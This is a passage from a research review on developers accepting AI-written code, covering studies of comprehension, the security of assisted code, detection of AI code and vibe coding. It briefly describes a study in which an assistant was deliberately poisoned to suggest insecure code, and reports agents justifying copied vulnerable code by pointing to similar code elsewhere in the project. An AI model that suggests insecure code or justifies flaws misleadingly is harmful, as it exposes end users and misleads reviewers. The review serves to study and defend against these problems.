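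Participants who had the assistant write everything would look much the same in acceptance data as those who had it write code and then asked about it, since both groups accepted large pieces of generated code. The second group differed only in asking questions afterwards, which took about four and a half extra minutes.

The quiz tested what people had learned about a library, not whether they understood a particular change. Other experiments come closer to testing that. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), researchers asked students to recall a line from the code they had just submitted. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 85% recalled one accurately, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used ChatGPT. Two days later, the figures were 65% and 45%, and 41% of the ChatGPT group couldn't recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. Remembering a line isn't the same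 as understanding it, but memory matters when something breaks, as it did in Oertel and colleagues' search for planted errors.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025), in *Faster but Not Wiser*, found no such loss. They had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar web application of about 3,800 lines, first without Copilot and then with it. The students worked faster and passed more tests with Copilot, but did about equally well on questions about the program (p = 0.59). Because everyone worked without Copilot first, what they learned about the program then may have hidden a loss.

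Going back to look at code they had written seemed to matter more. Students with higher comprehension scores did this 4.7 times as often as those with lower scores. Oertel and colleagues found a similar pattern in how participants used the chat assistant. Those whose finished programs contained more of the assistant's lines, and those who pasted more of the task description into their prompts, took longer to find the planted errors. Neither study shows whether the habits produced the understanding or stronger programmers had better habits to begin with.

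### Working with a partner or with Copilot

People who program together ask each other questions, which is one way to check that both understand the code. Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, tested whether this also happens with an AI assistant. At Saarland University in Germany, they gave 19 computer science students 45 minutes to fill in missing parts of a password manager of about 400 lines. Twelve worked in six pairs without AI, and seven worked alone with Copilot, which at the time ran on OpenAI's early Codex model and had no chat window in their setup.

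The researchers recorded the pairs' conversations and asked those working alone to think aloud. They divided the recordings into episodes, each starting when someone needed or offered knowledge, and classified them by how they ended. Some ended with understanding, when a person said something like "I get it" or put the explanation in their own words. Others ended in trust, when the person accepted an answer without fully understanding it. The rest ended when people gave up, got sidetracked or decided the question didn't matter.

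Episodes ended in trust more than twice as often with Copilot as with a human partner. In many sessions, students accepted its suggestions with little scrutiny and assumed that the code would work. But human pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, while students with Copilot averaged 18. If "twice as often" refers to the share of episodes, as the researchers' chart suggests, the number of episodes ending in trust per session may not have differed much. The students with Copilot mainly had fewer exchanges that ended with someone understanding.

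Part of the gap may also arise because a student who understands a partner's explanation has a reason to say so, whereas a student alone with Copilot may understand a line and say nothing. One person did all the labelling, although four others checked a sample. With only 13 sessions, a few unusually trusting students could also have a large effect on the result.

In Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025), Sven Apel, who leads the group, attributed the difference to "a certain degree of complacency". This is his interpretation, since the study didn't measure motives. Other possible reasons in the paper include the time limit, the effort of checking and the lack of consequences for mistakes.

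The university's statement also says that developers learn less from AI-generated code, which oversimplifies the results. A larger share of episodes ended with the student receiving the knowledge when using Copilot than when working in human pairs, partly because the pairs got sidetracked in about one episode in eight. Copilot also sometimes taught people things. Most of those using it forgot the command that saves a change to the database until Copilot suggested it in one function. They then realised that several other functions needed it too, which they could do only because they had read the suggestion.

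### Why developers approve code they do not understand

The effort of rewriting has the most direct support from developers as a reason for approving code they do not understand, since half of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that it was theirs. Oertel and colleagues' participants took about 25 minutes to write a small program by hand and about 15 with the assistant. When they later searched both programs for errors, they took only 30 seconds longer on average with the AI-assisted one, although they also missed more errors in it. For a tiny program, accepting a weaker understanding therefore saves a lot of time. But none of these studies varied the effort of rewriting to see whether approvals changed, so the link between that effort and the decision to approve rests on self-report.

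Instead of rewriting code they don't understand, developers can ask the agent to explain it or write something simpler. This took a few extra minutes in Shen and Tamkin's trial, much less time than starting again would take. Developers can also accept the code and check it later, as Mozannar and colleagues observed some doing, but they may never get around to checking it.

The effect of plausible-looking code is harder to study with surveys, because a developer who is completely taken in by a piece of code believes they understand it and would truthfully deny approving code they didn't understand. Surveys will therefore tend to underestimate this cause. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and in Sonar's, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, but these are only the people who noticed. Better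 evidence would come from testing developers on code with known flaws. The closest we have is security experiments, in which people with AI help have been overconfident about their code.

The evidence for overload goes beyond self-report, but it concerns commands rather than code. Anthropic's testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests. This looks like fatigue or habit, and it matches what Parasuraman and Manzey reported from older automation research. However, the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along, which could explain some of the decline. The result also may not apply to diffs, since reading a diff is slower and more varied than clicking through requests. Still, it fits Wu and colleagues' finding that approving code without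 understanding it was associated more with monitoring and interruptions than with difficult code.

Social pressure has the least evidence behind it, only one weak correlation and comments such as "Unfortunately we are very pressured to use it," from a respondent who said agents were making more work than they saved. Developers might also blame pressure because it's a more comfortable explanation than carelessness. Researchers could test the effect of pressure by comparing similar teams that do and don't reward people for the number of changes they merge.

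The lost-practice explanation is that developers who accept code without working through it learn less, become worse at judging the next piece, and so accept more code they don't understand. This explanation has the strongest experimental support, but only for the first step. Shen and Tamkin's trial supports the claim that they learn less over a single session, at least among people who hand over the thinking. The students' poor recall of their own code after two days points the same way. None of these studies followed developers for months to see whether their judgment got worse or they approved more code they didn't understand.

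In Wu and colleagues' survey, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. But a student in Balepur and colleagues' experiment saw little point in learning it all "when the AI can build it out for you". One reason to learn it is that somebody still has to notice when the AI makes a mistake, and finding errors was the part of Shen and Tamkin's quiz where people with AI did worst.

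## Is accepted AI code less secure, and do the people who accept it notice?

Approving AI-written code without understanding it may cause no harm, because much of that code is sound. The harm depends on how often the code contains vulnerabilities and how often somebody catches them. Some researchers test a model's code before anyone reviews or edits it. Others compare the code people submit when they program with and without an assistant, or search published projects for code that an AI apparently wrote. Results from these three methods aren't interchangeable, because a person can reject a flawed suggestion or add a flaw to a sound one.

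### What models write before anyone checks it

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pearce and colleagues had GitHub Copilot write 1,689 programs in 2021 and found vulnerabilities in about 40% of them. Pearce's team chose situations that invite well-known mistakes, so the figure doesn't describe AI-written code in general. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) notes that another team found weaknesses in only about 2% of Copilot's answers to general programming exercises. The share of suggestions with a flaw therefore depends heavily on what the developer is building, and for ordinary work it probably falls between these figures.

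In a 2023 repeat of Pearce's experiment, 27.3% of suggestions were insecure, down from 36.5%, according to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024). Asare and colleagues recreated situations in which human programmers had once introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot repeated the mistake about a third of the time, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). This doesn't show that Copilot is more secure than human programmers, because the study included only cases where a human had failed, which made the humans' rate 100% by design.

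Recent tests are mixed on whether newer models write more secure code. In *Securing AI-Generated Code*, Surikov (2026) gave four of Anthropic's Claude models 26 requests for Python code in areas prone to dangerous flaws such as SQL injection, repeating each request up to 20 times. Two scanners, Bandit and CodeQL (which Hamer and colleagues also used), found nothing wrong with 54% of the first drafts from Claude Opus 4.8, 47% from Sonnet 4.6, 35% from the newer Sonnet 5 and 31% from Haiku 4.5.

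Running real attacks against a finished program gives firmer evidence of its security than a scanner does. The BaxBench benchmark has AI write the server side of a web application, tests whether it works, and then attacks it. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, a 2026 paper, reports three runs of 28 tasks each with no mention of security in the request. Of the applications that worked, 17 of 26, 16 of 23 and 18 of 24 withstood every attack, or about 70% overall. In a repeat of the first run with reminders written to match the attacks, 23 of 27 working applications withstood them all. A developer would need to know which attacks to expect to write such reminders.

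Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, conclude from earlier benchmarks that newer models write fewer vulnerabilities, though still a fair number. Their own experiment shows that the number also depends on the code already in the project. They took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a vulnerability had once let the program misuse memory, deleted the code there and asked an agent to write it again. They did this with two versions of each project, one where similar code elsewhere contained the safety check that prevents the flaw and one where it didn't. The request was identical for both, and afterwards the researchers ran the program on an input known to trigger the original flaw.

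With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 91 of 100 attempts passed when the similar code was safe and 42 when it was unsafe. Across five agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, the gap averaged 35 percentage points and was never below 25. The gap would probably be smaller in most real projects, because the researchers rewrote the similar code by hand to make it consistently safe or unsafe. Warning the agents not to copy bugs from existing code narrowed the gap but did not eliminate it.

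When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review the vulnerable code they had written, the agents identified the flaw about 70% of the time. Asked why they had written the code that way, the agents pointed to similar code elsewhere in the project in about 77% of cases. This could mislead a human reviewer, who may take consistency with the rest of the project as a good sign.

These tests don't show whether a person would have done better. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared code from more than 17,000 GitHub projects with code that ChatGPT and two open models wrote from descriptions of the same functions. A scanner flagged about 5,000 more AI samples than human ones in Python and about 18,000 more in Java, out of more than 500,000 samples in the whole study. Egli and Balebako (2026) object in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by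 Humans* that the models arguably had a different task, since they started from a short description taken from the finished human code. The human programmers also knew the rest of their project, which the models never saw.

### What people submit after using an assistant

Experiments avoid that problem by giving people the same task with and without an assistant. Four of them reached different conclusions. (Codex here means OpenAI's early model, not its current coding agent.)

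| Study | People | Assistant | Task | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandoval and colleagues, 2022 | 58 students | Codex | A shopping list in C | Serious flaws at most 10% more frequent |
| Perry and colleagues, 2023 | 47, mostly students | Codex | Five short tasks in Python, JavaScript and C | Less secure on four of the five |
| Asare and colleagues, 2024 | 25 students and professionals | Copilot | Two programs in C | More secure on the harder one only |
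| Jost and colleagues, 2026 | 159, mostly professionals | Google's Gemini | A website with logins, in Python | No significant difference |

Sandoval and colleagues gave students two weeks to write eleven functions in C, a language in which a small mistake can let a program read or overwrite memory it shouldn't touch. The study's 10% figure is an upper limit on the increase in security flaws among students with the AI assistant, not a measured increase, so the result is consistent with anything from a small increase in flaws to a decrease. Among students with the assistant, 63% of the flaws came from code they had written themselves and 36% from suggestions they had accepted. This doesn't show that the suggestions were safer, because the split depends on how much of the code came from each source. Only 58 of the 105 students who signed up completed any code to analyse, which could skew the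 comparison if different kinds of people dropped out of each group.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, the experiment people most often cite against AI assistants, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 33 people an assistant and 14 people none. When asked to encrypt and decrypt a message, about half of the assisted group wrote an insecure solution, as did two of the 14 others. When asked to sign a message digitally, 3% of the assisted group wrote a secure solution, compared with 21% of the others.

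Another of their tasks was to add a student's name and age to an SQL database. The assistant often built the command by joining pieces of text, as in the flawed login in the first section. According to the paper's text, 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the others submitted code vulnerable to SQL injection, a statistically significant difference. But the paper's table of results gives 21% for the others, which is three people instead of one, and with three the difference could easily be due to chance.

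The evidence is weaker than the abstract's wording, which says that people with an assistant wrote "significantly less secure code". After the researchers adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, the assisted group's odds of writing a secure solution were about 47% lower across all the tasks (p = 0.056). No single task showed a significant effect after they corrected for testing five tasks. The results still clearly lean toward less secure code with an assistant, but the comparison group had only 14 people.

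Asare and colleagues had people write a sign-in program and one that processes transactions. According to Jost and colleagues' summary, Copilot was associated with more secure solutions to the more complex problem and made no difference on the easier one.

Jost and colleagues' own experiment is the largest of the four. They hired developers through the freelance platform Upwork and assigned them to the free version of Gemini, the paid version or no AI. Everyone was told to pay attention to security while building a website where users register, log in and keep a list of links. Two researchers checked each working website for five kinds of flaw and gave a point for each one it avoided. The average scores out of five were 1.81 without AI, 2.07 with the free version and 2.26 with the paid one. All three are poor, and the differences could be due to chance (p = 0.077). More experienced programmers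 scored higher.

### Why the experiments disagree

The two studies partly agree. Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security on their one C task, which matches the result from Sandoval and colleagues. The clearest harm came from Python tasks on encryption and digital signatures, where developers have to choose among ready-made tools, some of them unsafe. Sandoval's students worked with lists and memory and didn't have to make that choice.

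An assistant's effect also depends on what people would have done without it. The assistant in Perry's study suggested SQL queries built by joining strings to people who might otherwise have looked up the safe way. In Jost's study, about 21% of the developers without AI left their websites open to SQL injection, compared with 7% and 14% of those using the free and paid versions of Gemini. Gemini was newer than Codex, the model in Perry's study, and may have suggested the safe version more often. The gap was larger for passwords, which 40% of developers without AI stored insecurely, compared with 17% and 20% of those using Gemini.

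Gemini made almost no difference to some of the other flaws. More than 90% of the websites in every group let another site send requests in the name of a logged-in user. The developer has to add protection against this attack, and the website works just as well without it. Assistants may help most with mistakes that have a familiar correct version and least with protections that developers don't think to ask for, although a single study is weak evidence for this.

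The studies also measure security differently. Sandoval and colleagues used the rate of serious flaws, Perry and colleagues sorted answers into categories such as "secure" and "partially secure", and Jost and colleagues scored websites out of five, excluding any that didn't work. If an assistant helps weaker programmers finish, their code enters the sample, which can make the assisted group look less secure even if the assistant made nobody's code worse.

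Finally, most of the studies are small. Jost and colleagues calculated that they needed 159 people in three groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Studies of 25, 47 and 58 people can easily miss an effect of that size, and when they do detect one, they are likely to overestimate its size.

### Forty-four professionals and two security tasks

Mousavi and colleagues recently studied 44 professional developers, hired through the platform Freelancer, and looked closely at what they asked Copilot. Each developer did one Java programming task with Copilot and another without it. The researchers varied which task came first and which one came with Copilot. Copilot was running GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced. Participants had two hours in total, could use the internet throughout, and knew that the researchers would judge whether their code worked and whether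 it was secure.

The easier task was to set up an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 participants succeeded, in an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. The harder task was to let an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission but without their password. This takes several exchanges between the application, the user and Google. With Copilot, 20 of 22 participants produced working code, in an average of 23 minutes, compared with 10 of 22 in an average of 62 minutes without it.

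No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 participants with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the encryption standard, which attackers know how to break. Three participants, one of them with Copilot, submitted code that accepted any certificate, as did the snippet with the empty braces that Fischer and colleagues found in many Android apps.

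All 44 left out the hostname check. A program needs to confirm that a trusted organisation issued the server's certificate and that the name on the certificate is the name of the intended server. Java's standard tools do the first check unless the developer switches it off, but in this task the developer had to add the hostname check.

Suppose a banking app checks that a server's certificate is genuine but not that it belongs to the bank. An attacker who controls a café's wifi can buy a website, get a genuine certificate for it, and present that certificate when the app tries to reach the bank. The app accepts it and sends the attacker the data intended for the bank.

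Normally, the bank's server sends the bank's certificate, so an ordinary test of the connection won't reveal the problem. Like other errors of omission, it is also easy to miss when reading the code.

The harder task had similar gaps. Every participant who got far enough for the researchers to assess their code stored the application's own secret key unencrypted. None included the standard protection that stops an attacker from intercepting Google's reply and using it in another program. Two participants without Copilot also sent sensitive data over an unencrypted connection.

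"Not fully secure" is a strict standard, because one missing protection is enough to fail it. When everyone fails, the measure can't show whether one group did worse. The counts of individual mistakes were also nearly the same, so Copilot doesn't seem to have made the code less secure. But it did help people finish more programs, and only a program that runs can leak users' email. On the harder task, developers with Copilot produced 20 programs that worked but were insecure, compared with 10 from developers without it. The Stack Overflow group in Acar and colleagues' experiment showed the same pattern.

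### Asking for a security review

Only seven of Mousavi and colleagues' participants mentioned security to Copilot, and five of them had copied the words from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One asked Copilot to review finished code "from a security perspective" and received several useful recommendations, but did not act on them. The other began by telling Copilot that it was a security expert. The code in Copilot's first answer still accepted any certificate, but included a note to replace that part before real use. When the participant asked Copilot to double-check, it fixed the problem.

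The researchers then tried this on the other participants' conversations. They reopened the 38 chat sessions that Copilot had kept and asked it to review the code and improve it based on security best practices. Copilot fixed 13 of the 14 cases of outdated encryption and the one case where the code accepted any certificate. It fixed 42% of the missing hostname checks and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest.

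A general request for a security review helped much less with the Gmail task. Copilot recommended storing secrets more safely but couldn't undo the way the developer had already stored them, and it never mentioned the missing protection against interception. So such a request is useful and takes little effort, but a developer who treats the reply as proof that the code is secure will often be wrong. Firouzi and Ghafari's results with GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern.

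The researchers wrote these requests themselves after the sessions had ended, so the results show what Copilot could do, but not what developers would do with its answers. One participant, for example, received good recommendations and ignored them.

### Did they know their code was insecure?

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked participants whether they agreed that they had solved it securely. Across the two tasks, 31 of 44 answers from people who used Copilot agreed, as did 31 of 44 from people who didn't. All the answers that agreed were wrong by the researchers' standard. Only three answers from people with Copilot and eight from people without it said the solution was insecure, a difference that could be due to chance.

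Some of these people may have meant that their code was reasonably secure, or as secure as they could make it in the time they had. Even so, the answers suggest that professionals overestimate the security of their code with or without AI.

In Perry and colleagues' study, the assistant seemed to make people more confident. On every task, the assisted group rated their own solutions as more secure, on average, than the unassisted group did, though the assisted group's solutions were often less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, those with the assistant rated their code 3.5 out of 5 for security on average, and those without it rated theirs 2.0. People who wrote secure code trusted the assistant less. On a task about keeping a program out of certain files, trust averaged 1.5 among people with secure solutions and 4.0 among those with insecure ones.

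Distrust may have led people to check more, or people who knew more about security may have both distrusted the assistant and written better code. The study can't distinguish between these explanations. Of the secure answers, 87% differed substantially from anything the assistant had produced, so secure code rarely came from accepting a suggestion unchanged. On the SQL task, people without security experience copied about a quarter of the assistant's outputs, and people with it copied about 7%.

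One of Jost and colleagues' participants trusted Gemini's code because they were "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations to know if the code provided is insecure". It can make sense to trust an assistant that knows more than you do, but then nobody is left to catch its mistakes.

A laboratory study of 30 professionals by Oh and colleagues, as described by Jost and colleagues, comes closest to directly testing whether developers notice insecure suggestions. The researchers deliberately "poisoned" the assistant that some participants used so that it would suggest insecure code. Those participants were more likely to write insecure code, so professional developers failed to catch at least some of the bad suggestions.

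Developers' own accounts are more reassuring. In Klemmer and colleagues' interviews with 27 software professionals, participants said they generally mistrusted AI suggestions and checked them much as they would a colleague's code, although they also used assistants for security-critical work. The interviews didn't test how well participants spotted risks, so they can't show whether that ability matched their confidence. *Insecure by design?*, by Glas, Nirschl and colleagues, nevertheless cites them as evidence of a mismatch. The experiments of Perry and Mousavi are better evidence for it.

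*From Preventive to Reactive*, a 2026 study of 15 professional engineers, found that developers using an assistant think about security while reviewing code instead of while writing it. That could work if reviewing brought the same questions to mind, but someone reviewing a finished connection sees twenty reasonable lines and may not think to look for a missing hostname check. Someone writing the connection from scratch might at least come across the check in the documentation, though in Mousavi's study the people without Copilot missed it too.

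### AI-written code in published projects

Laboratory tasks are short and nobody has to maintain the code afterwards, so researchers have also studied AI-written code in real projects, where they first have to work out which code an AI wrote. Fu and colleagues collected pieces of code from GitHub projects whose developers had used Copilot and two other assistants. According to Mousavi and colleagues, about 30% of the pieces contained security weaknesses, of 43 types.

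Schreiber and Tippe (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, searched GitHub in February 2024 for phrases such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". They kept the 7,703 files where the phrase appeared in a comment and treated everything from that line onwards as AI-written. More than 90% of the files credited ChatGPT. CodeQL flagged 12.1% of the files, and these averaged about 4.5 warnings each. Python files were flagged roughly twice as often as JavaScript files.

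Both figures leave out people who use AI without saying so, who are probably the majority and more likely to be professionals. The method can also mislabel code, because a developer may have rewritten everything below the comment by hand. Neither figure is compared with one for human-written code from the same projects, so they can't show that AI made the projects less secure.

A scanner warning isn't a confirmed vulnerability either. A scanner may flag a program that inserts a name into an SQL command, as the flawed login does, even if the name always comes from a fixed list inside the program and no visitor can change it. Schreiber and Tippe also ran CodeQL with rules that include general code quality checks, so some of their warnings concern code that is hard to maintain rather than code that anyone could attack.

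Scanners also miss real flaws, especially when the flaw is something missing from the code. Mousavi and colleagues found that a respected scanner for encryption mistakes missed the ones in their connection task. They knew of no tool that could find the mistakes in the Gmail task, so two people read every solution. The true share of vulnerable files could therefore be higher or lower than 12.1%. Successful attacks, such as those in BaxBench, prove that a vulnerability exists, but researchers can't easily write attacks for thousands of unrelated files.

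Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, built a detector to identify AI-written code without relying on developers to disclose it, and applied it to changes in GitHub's 1,000 most popular projects. They report that some types of vulnerability are more common in code the detector labelled as AI-written, and that flaws from AI last longer when people review the changes only superficially.

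Their detector is a weak point, though. The human examples used to evaluate it date from 2008 to 2010, which guarantees that no modern AI wrote them, but the AI examples are recent. Programming habits changed a lot in between, so a detector could score well partly by telling old code from new. *Agent or Human?* (2026) warns more generally that once someone removes an agent's signature from a saved change, later detection can't recover it.

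The other common clue is a signature, a line that some agents add to the description of each change to say they helped write it. But *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that Copilot, the most widely adopted tool, leaves almost no trace in projects' histories. A project may also contain a file of instructions for an agent. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) treats such a file as evidence that the project uses an agent, but not as proof that the agent wrote any particular code.

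Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* avoids the scanner problem by starting from publicly reported vulnerabilities. These are listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue of individual flaws in particular products, whereas CWE lists types of flaw. The group traces each vulnerability back to the change that introduced it and looks for signs of AI. By 24 March 2026, it had examined 46,831 security notices and linked 78 vulnerabilities to AI-written code, rating 43 of them high or critical. An AI model, GPT-5.4, checks the links, and the group warns that the results may contain errors.

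The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and at least 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. The magazine opens the article by saying that AI tools are "flooding software with new vulnerabilities", but the count could also have risen because there was more AI-written code, or because more of it carried a signature. Without knowing how much AI-written code there is, nobody can turn the count into a rate and compare it with the rate for human-written code.

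The tiny share of security notices linked to AI isn't reassuring either. Hanqing Zhao, a researcher on the project, told The Register for *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* that the count is a lower bound, not a ratio. Zhao's example was OpenClaw, a program whose developers appear to have relied heavily on vibe coding. It has had more than 300 security notices, but someone had removed most traces of AI, and the team could confidently link only about 20 of the notices to AI-written code.

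## What is vibe coding, and what happens when nobody reads the code?

Most people in the studies so far could read the code they accepted, though some skimmed it. Vibe coders don't read it at all. The term "vibe coding" is less than two years old, and people already disagree about what it covers.

### What the term first meant

Andrej Karpathy, who co-founded OpenAI and later led AI at Tesla, coined the term "vibe coding" in a post on X in February 2025. He described building an app by talking to an AI coding tool, often aloud, so he barely touched the keyboard. "I 'Accept All' always, I don't read the diffs anymore," he wrote. When he got an error message, he pasted it into the chat without comment, which usually fixed it. If it didn't, he worked around the bug or asked for random changes until it went away. The code grew beyond what he could easily follow, which he thought was "not too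 bad for throwaway weekend projects".

Karpathy could have read the code, and he had in mind projects that nobody would depend on. As the term spread, people applied it to those who couldn't read the code and were building software that others would depend on, and also to cases where somebody did read the code. Collins Dictionary made it the Word of the Year for 2025. The startup investor Y Combinator reported in March 2025 that AI had written almost all the code at a quarter of its newest companies. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) cites this as a sign of how quickly vibe coding is spreading. But founders may have read that code, so the figure doesn't show how many of these companies were vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

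By 2026, people were also using the term as an accusation. In May, some users of rsync, a program for copying and backing up files, found that a new version broke their backups. They noticed that its maintainer, Andrew Tridgell, had credited Claude on dozens of changes, and one publicly asked for the vibe coding to stop. Tridgell replied that he had used AI to add tests and extra safeguards. The credits don't show whether he read the code.

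The programmer Simon Willison objected to the wider use of the term within weeks of Karpathy's post, in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)* (2025). By vibe coding he means "building software with an LLM without reviewing the code it writes". He calls it software development if the developer reviews the AI's code, tests it thoroughly and can explain it to someone else. His rule for code that other people will rely on is to accept nothing he couldn't explain. He also didn't want "vibe coding" to become an insult, because he enjoys it and has published more than 80 experiments built that way. In *Vibe engineering* (October 2025), he suggested that phrase for careful work with AI, partly because he expected it to annoy people.

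### Why people vibe code and how they check the result

Fawzy and colleagues searched Google for blogs, forum posts and news articles about vibe coding from 2022 to 2025. This is grey literature, meaning it hasn't been through academic review. They kept 101 of the 154 sources they found and extracted 518 accounts of people's motives, experiences, opinions of the code, and ways of checking it.

Speed was the motive in 62% of the 140 accounts that included one, building something without programming skills in 14%, and learning in 11%. Of the accounts of the experience, 64% described quick success, while 11% described code that became so buggy or complicated that people gave up. Opinions of the code itself were much less favorable. The researchers classed 68% of them as "fast but flawed" and only 3% as describing high-quality code.

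The 132 accounts of checking break down like this:

| How people checked the code | Accounts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skipped testing and review | 48 | 36% |
| Tested or edited it by hand | 38 | 29% |
| Trusted it without checking | 24 | 18% |
| Left the checking to the AI | 13 | 10% |
| Pasted errors back in instead of finding the cause | 6 | 5% |
| Ran it to see whether it worked | 2 | 2% |
| Tried to check it but couldn't | 1 | 1% |

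These are shares of accounts, not of people, and one article could supply several. Fawzy and colleagues overlook this at one point, writing as if 29% of experienced developers adjusted or tested the code. They also chose sources that showed signs of vibe coding, such as using AI code almost unchanged or testing it very little, and left out experienced developers who checked everything. So the table can't show how common skipping checks is among people who code with AI. Some accounts are also second-hand. One filed under trust is a web page's general remark that businesses often trust AI-generated code uncritically.

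The 2% for running the code is almost certainly too low. Fawzy and colleagues count people who relied only on the code running as having skipped checks, so many of the 48 accounts in the first row probably describe someone who at least tried the program. Karpathy's way of working depends on running the program, since he asked for changes in response to what he saw.

The larger review, *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026), covers 266 sources published up to 9 September 2026, of which 76 are peer-reviewed and 190 are grey literature. It defines vibe coding as a person mainly describing what they want in ordinary language while a model writes and revises the code, regardless of how closely the person reviews it. It treats Karpathy's version as a stricter form.

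The sources that Siddeeq and colleagues reviewed describe more checking than Karpathy did. Of the 157 sources they counted on how people work, 69 mention testing pipelines or other systematic checks. This is compatible with the earlier review, because Fawzy and colleagues used a narrower definition that left out many of these careful developers. A claim about "vibe coders" can therefore be true under one definition and false under the other.

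The larger review, by Siddeeq and colleagues, found 272 mentions of safeguards, such as automated tests, human review, or running the code in a sandbox (a closed-off space where it can do little harm). Only 38 of these mentions came with an evaluation. In 149, the source only recommended the safeguard, and in the other 85 it described using the safeguard without measuring whether it helped. Of the 38 evaluations, 16 reported a benefit, eight reported a partial benefit or a benefit with a drawback, four reported a failure, and ten gave no separate result for the safeguard. All four failures involved automated checks. In one, the code passed its functional tests but still had security problems.

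Even the 16 benefits are hard to interpret, because several were reported for a whole tool, and the safeguard was only one part of it. Most of the evaluations also come from grey literature, often from reports on a particular tool, whose makers may have had reasons to want a good result. Twenty sources advised on when to avoid vibe coding altogether, but none evaluated that advice.

One author did most of the sorting in both reviews. A second author checked Siddeeq and colleagues' record of whether each source reported a gain or a loss, and the two agreed only moderately (a score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement). They settled their disagreements by discussion, and none of the review's overall ratings changed.

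### Choosing not to read and not being able to

Karpathy chose not to read the code because skipping it was quicker and more fun. People who have never programmed don't have that choice, and Fawzy and colleagues worry most about this group. They describe "a new class of vulnerable developers" who can build a product but can't fix it when it breaks. They cite a study by Feldman and Anderson in which people without training produced basic working programs with AI but struggled to say exactly what they wanted and to tell whether the program did it.

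Between these two groups are people who can read some code. In a study by Zi and colleagues, also cited by Fawzy and colleagues, students in a first programming course succeeded in only 32.5% of tasks that tested whether they understood AI-written code. Experts can also be beginners outside their own field, as some of Huang and colleagues' participants were. Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux operating system, wrote in the notes for a hobby audio project that he had vibe coded part of it because he knew little Python.

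A person who can't read code can still check a lot. They can use the program as a customer would, type nonsense into it, open it without logging in, and create a second account to see whether it shows them the first one's data. They can back up anything important and make sure they can restore it. They can also set a spending limit on any paid service the program uses, since Willison has heard of people running up thousands of dollars in charges. He advises beginners to ask someone more experienced to look at what they have built before they share it. These checks only cover behavior the person sees, though, and an attacker will look for how the program responds to unusual requests.

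Professional developers who don't read the code can still ask the right questions about it. They know that a login needs protection against SQL injection, that secret keys shouldn't appear in a web page, and that databases have access rules. They can read the few lines that handle payments, skip the much longer code that lays out the buttons, and read the rest later when something goes wrong.

However, professionals may find it hard to keep choosing well. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) admits that he no longer reviews every line an agent writes, even for software that other people use. He trusts Claude Code to get routine jobs right, such as fetching records from a database and sending them in a standard format. He compares this with his time as an engineering manager, when he used other teams' software without reading its code unless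 it misbehaved. The comparison still makes him uncomfortable because Claude Code, unlike another team, has no reputation to protect and doesn't have to answer for its mistakes.

Willison also worries about what he calls the normalization of deviance. Each time the unread code turns out to be fine, skipping the next review feels safer, until he skips one that mattered. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of routine tasks, it has about a 60% chance of completing 50 in a row without one (0.99^50), so a perfect record over 50 tasks is weak evidence that its error rate is below 1%. The record may also be worse than it looks, because developers who don't read the code count only the mistakes they notice.

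His substitute for reading the code has the same weakness. He no longer takes tests and documentation as evidence that someone took care over a project, since an agent can produce both in half an hour. He now gives more weight to whether somebody has used the software every day for two weeks. Daily use reveals bugs that get in the way, but it can miss security flaws, because owners use their own apps as intended and have no reason to try to steal their own data.

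### One missing rule in 170 apps

Lovable, a Swedish company, lets customers build web apps by describing them. Matt Palmer's *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) reported that many of these apps let strangers read their users' data. Palmer worked for Replit, a competitor, which gave him a reason to look for faults. However, an engineer at the data company Palantir independently found the same problem and posted about it.

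The affected apps kept their data with Supabase, an online database service that a visitor's browser can contact directly. When someone opens their profile, the page might send the first of these two requests (simplified here):

```
users?id=eq.42&select=name,photo
users?select=*
```

The first request is for the name and photo of user 42. But anyone can use their browser's built-in tools to see this request and send the second one instead, which is for everything in the table of users. Supabase can prevent this with row-level security, a set of database rules about who may read or change which records. If a rule lets people read only their own record, the second request returns at most one record. Without any such rules, it returns every record in the table.

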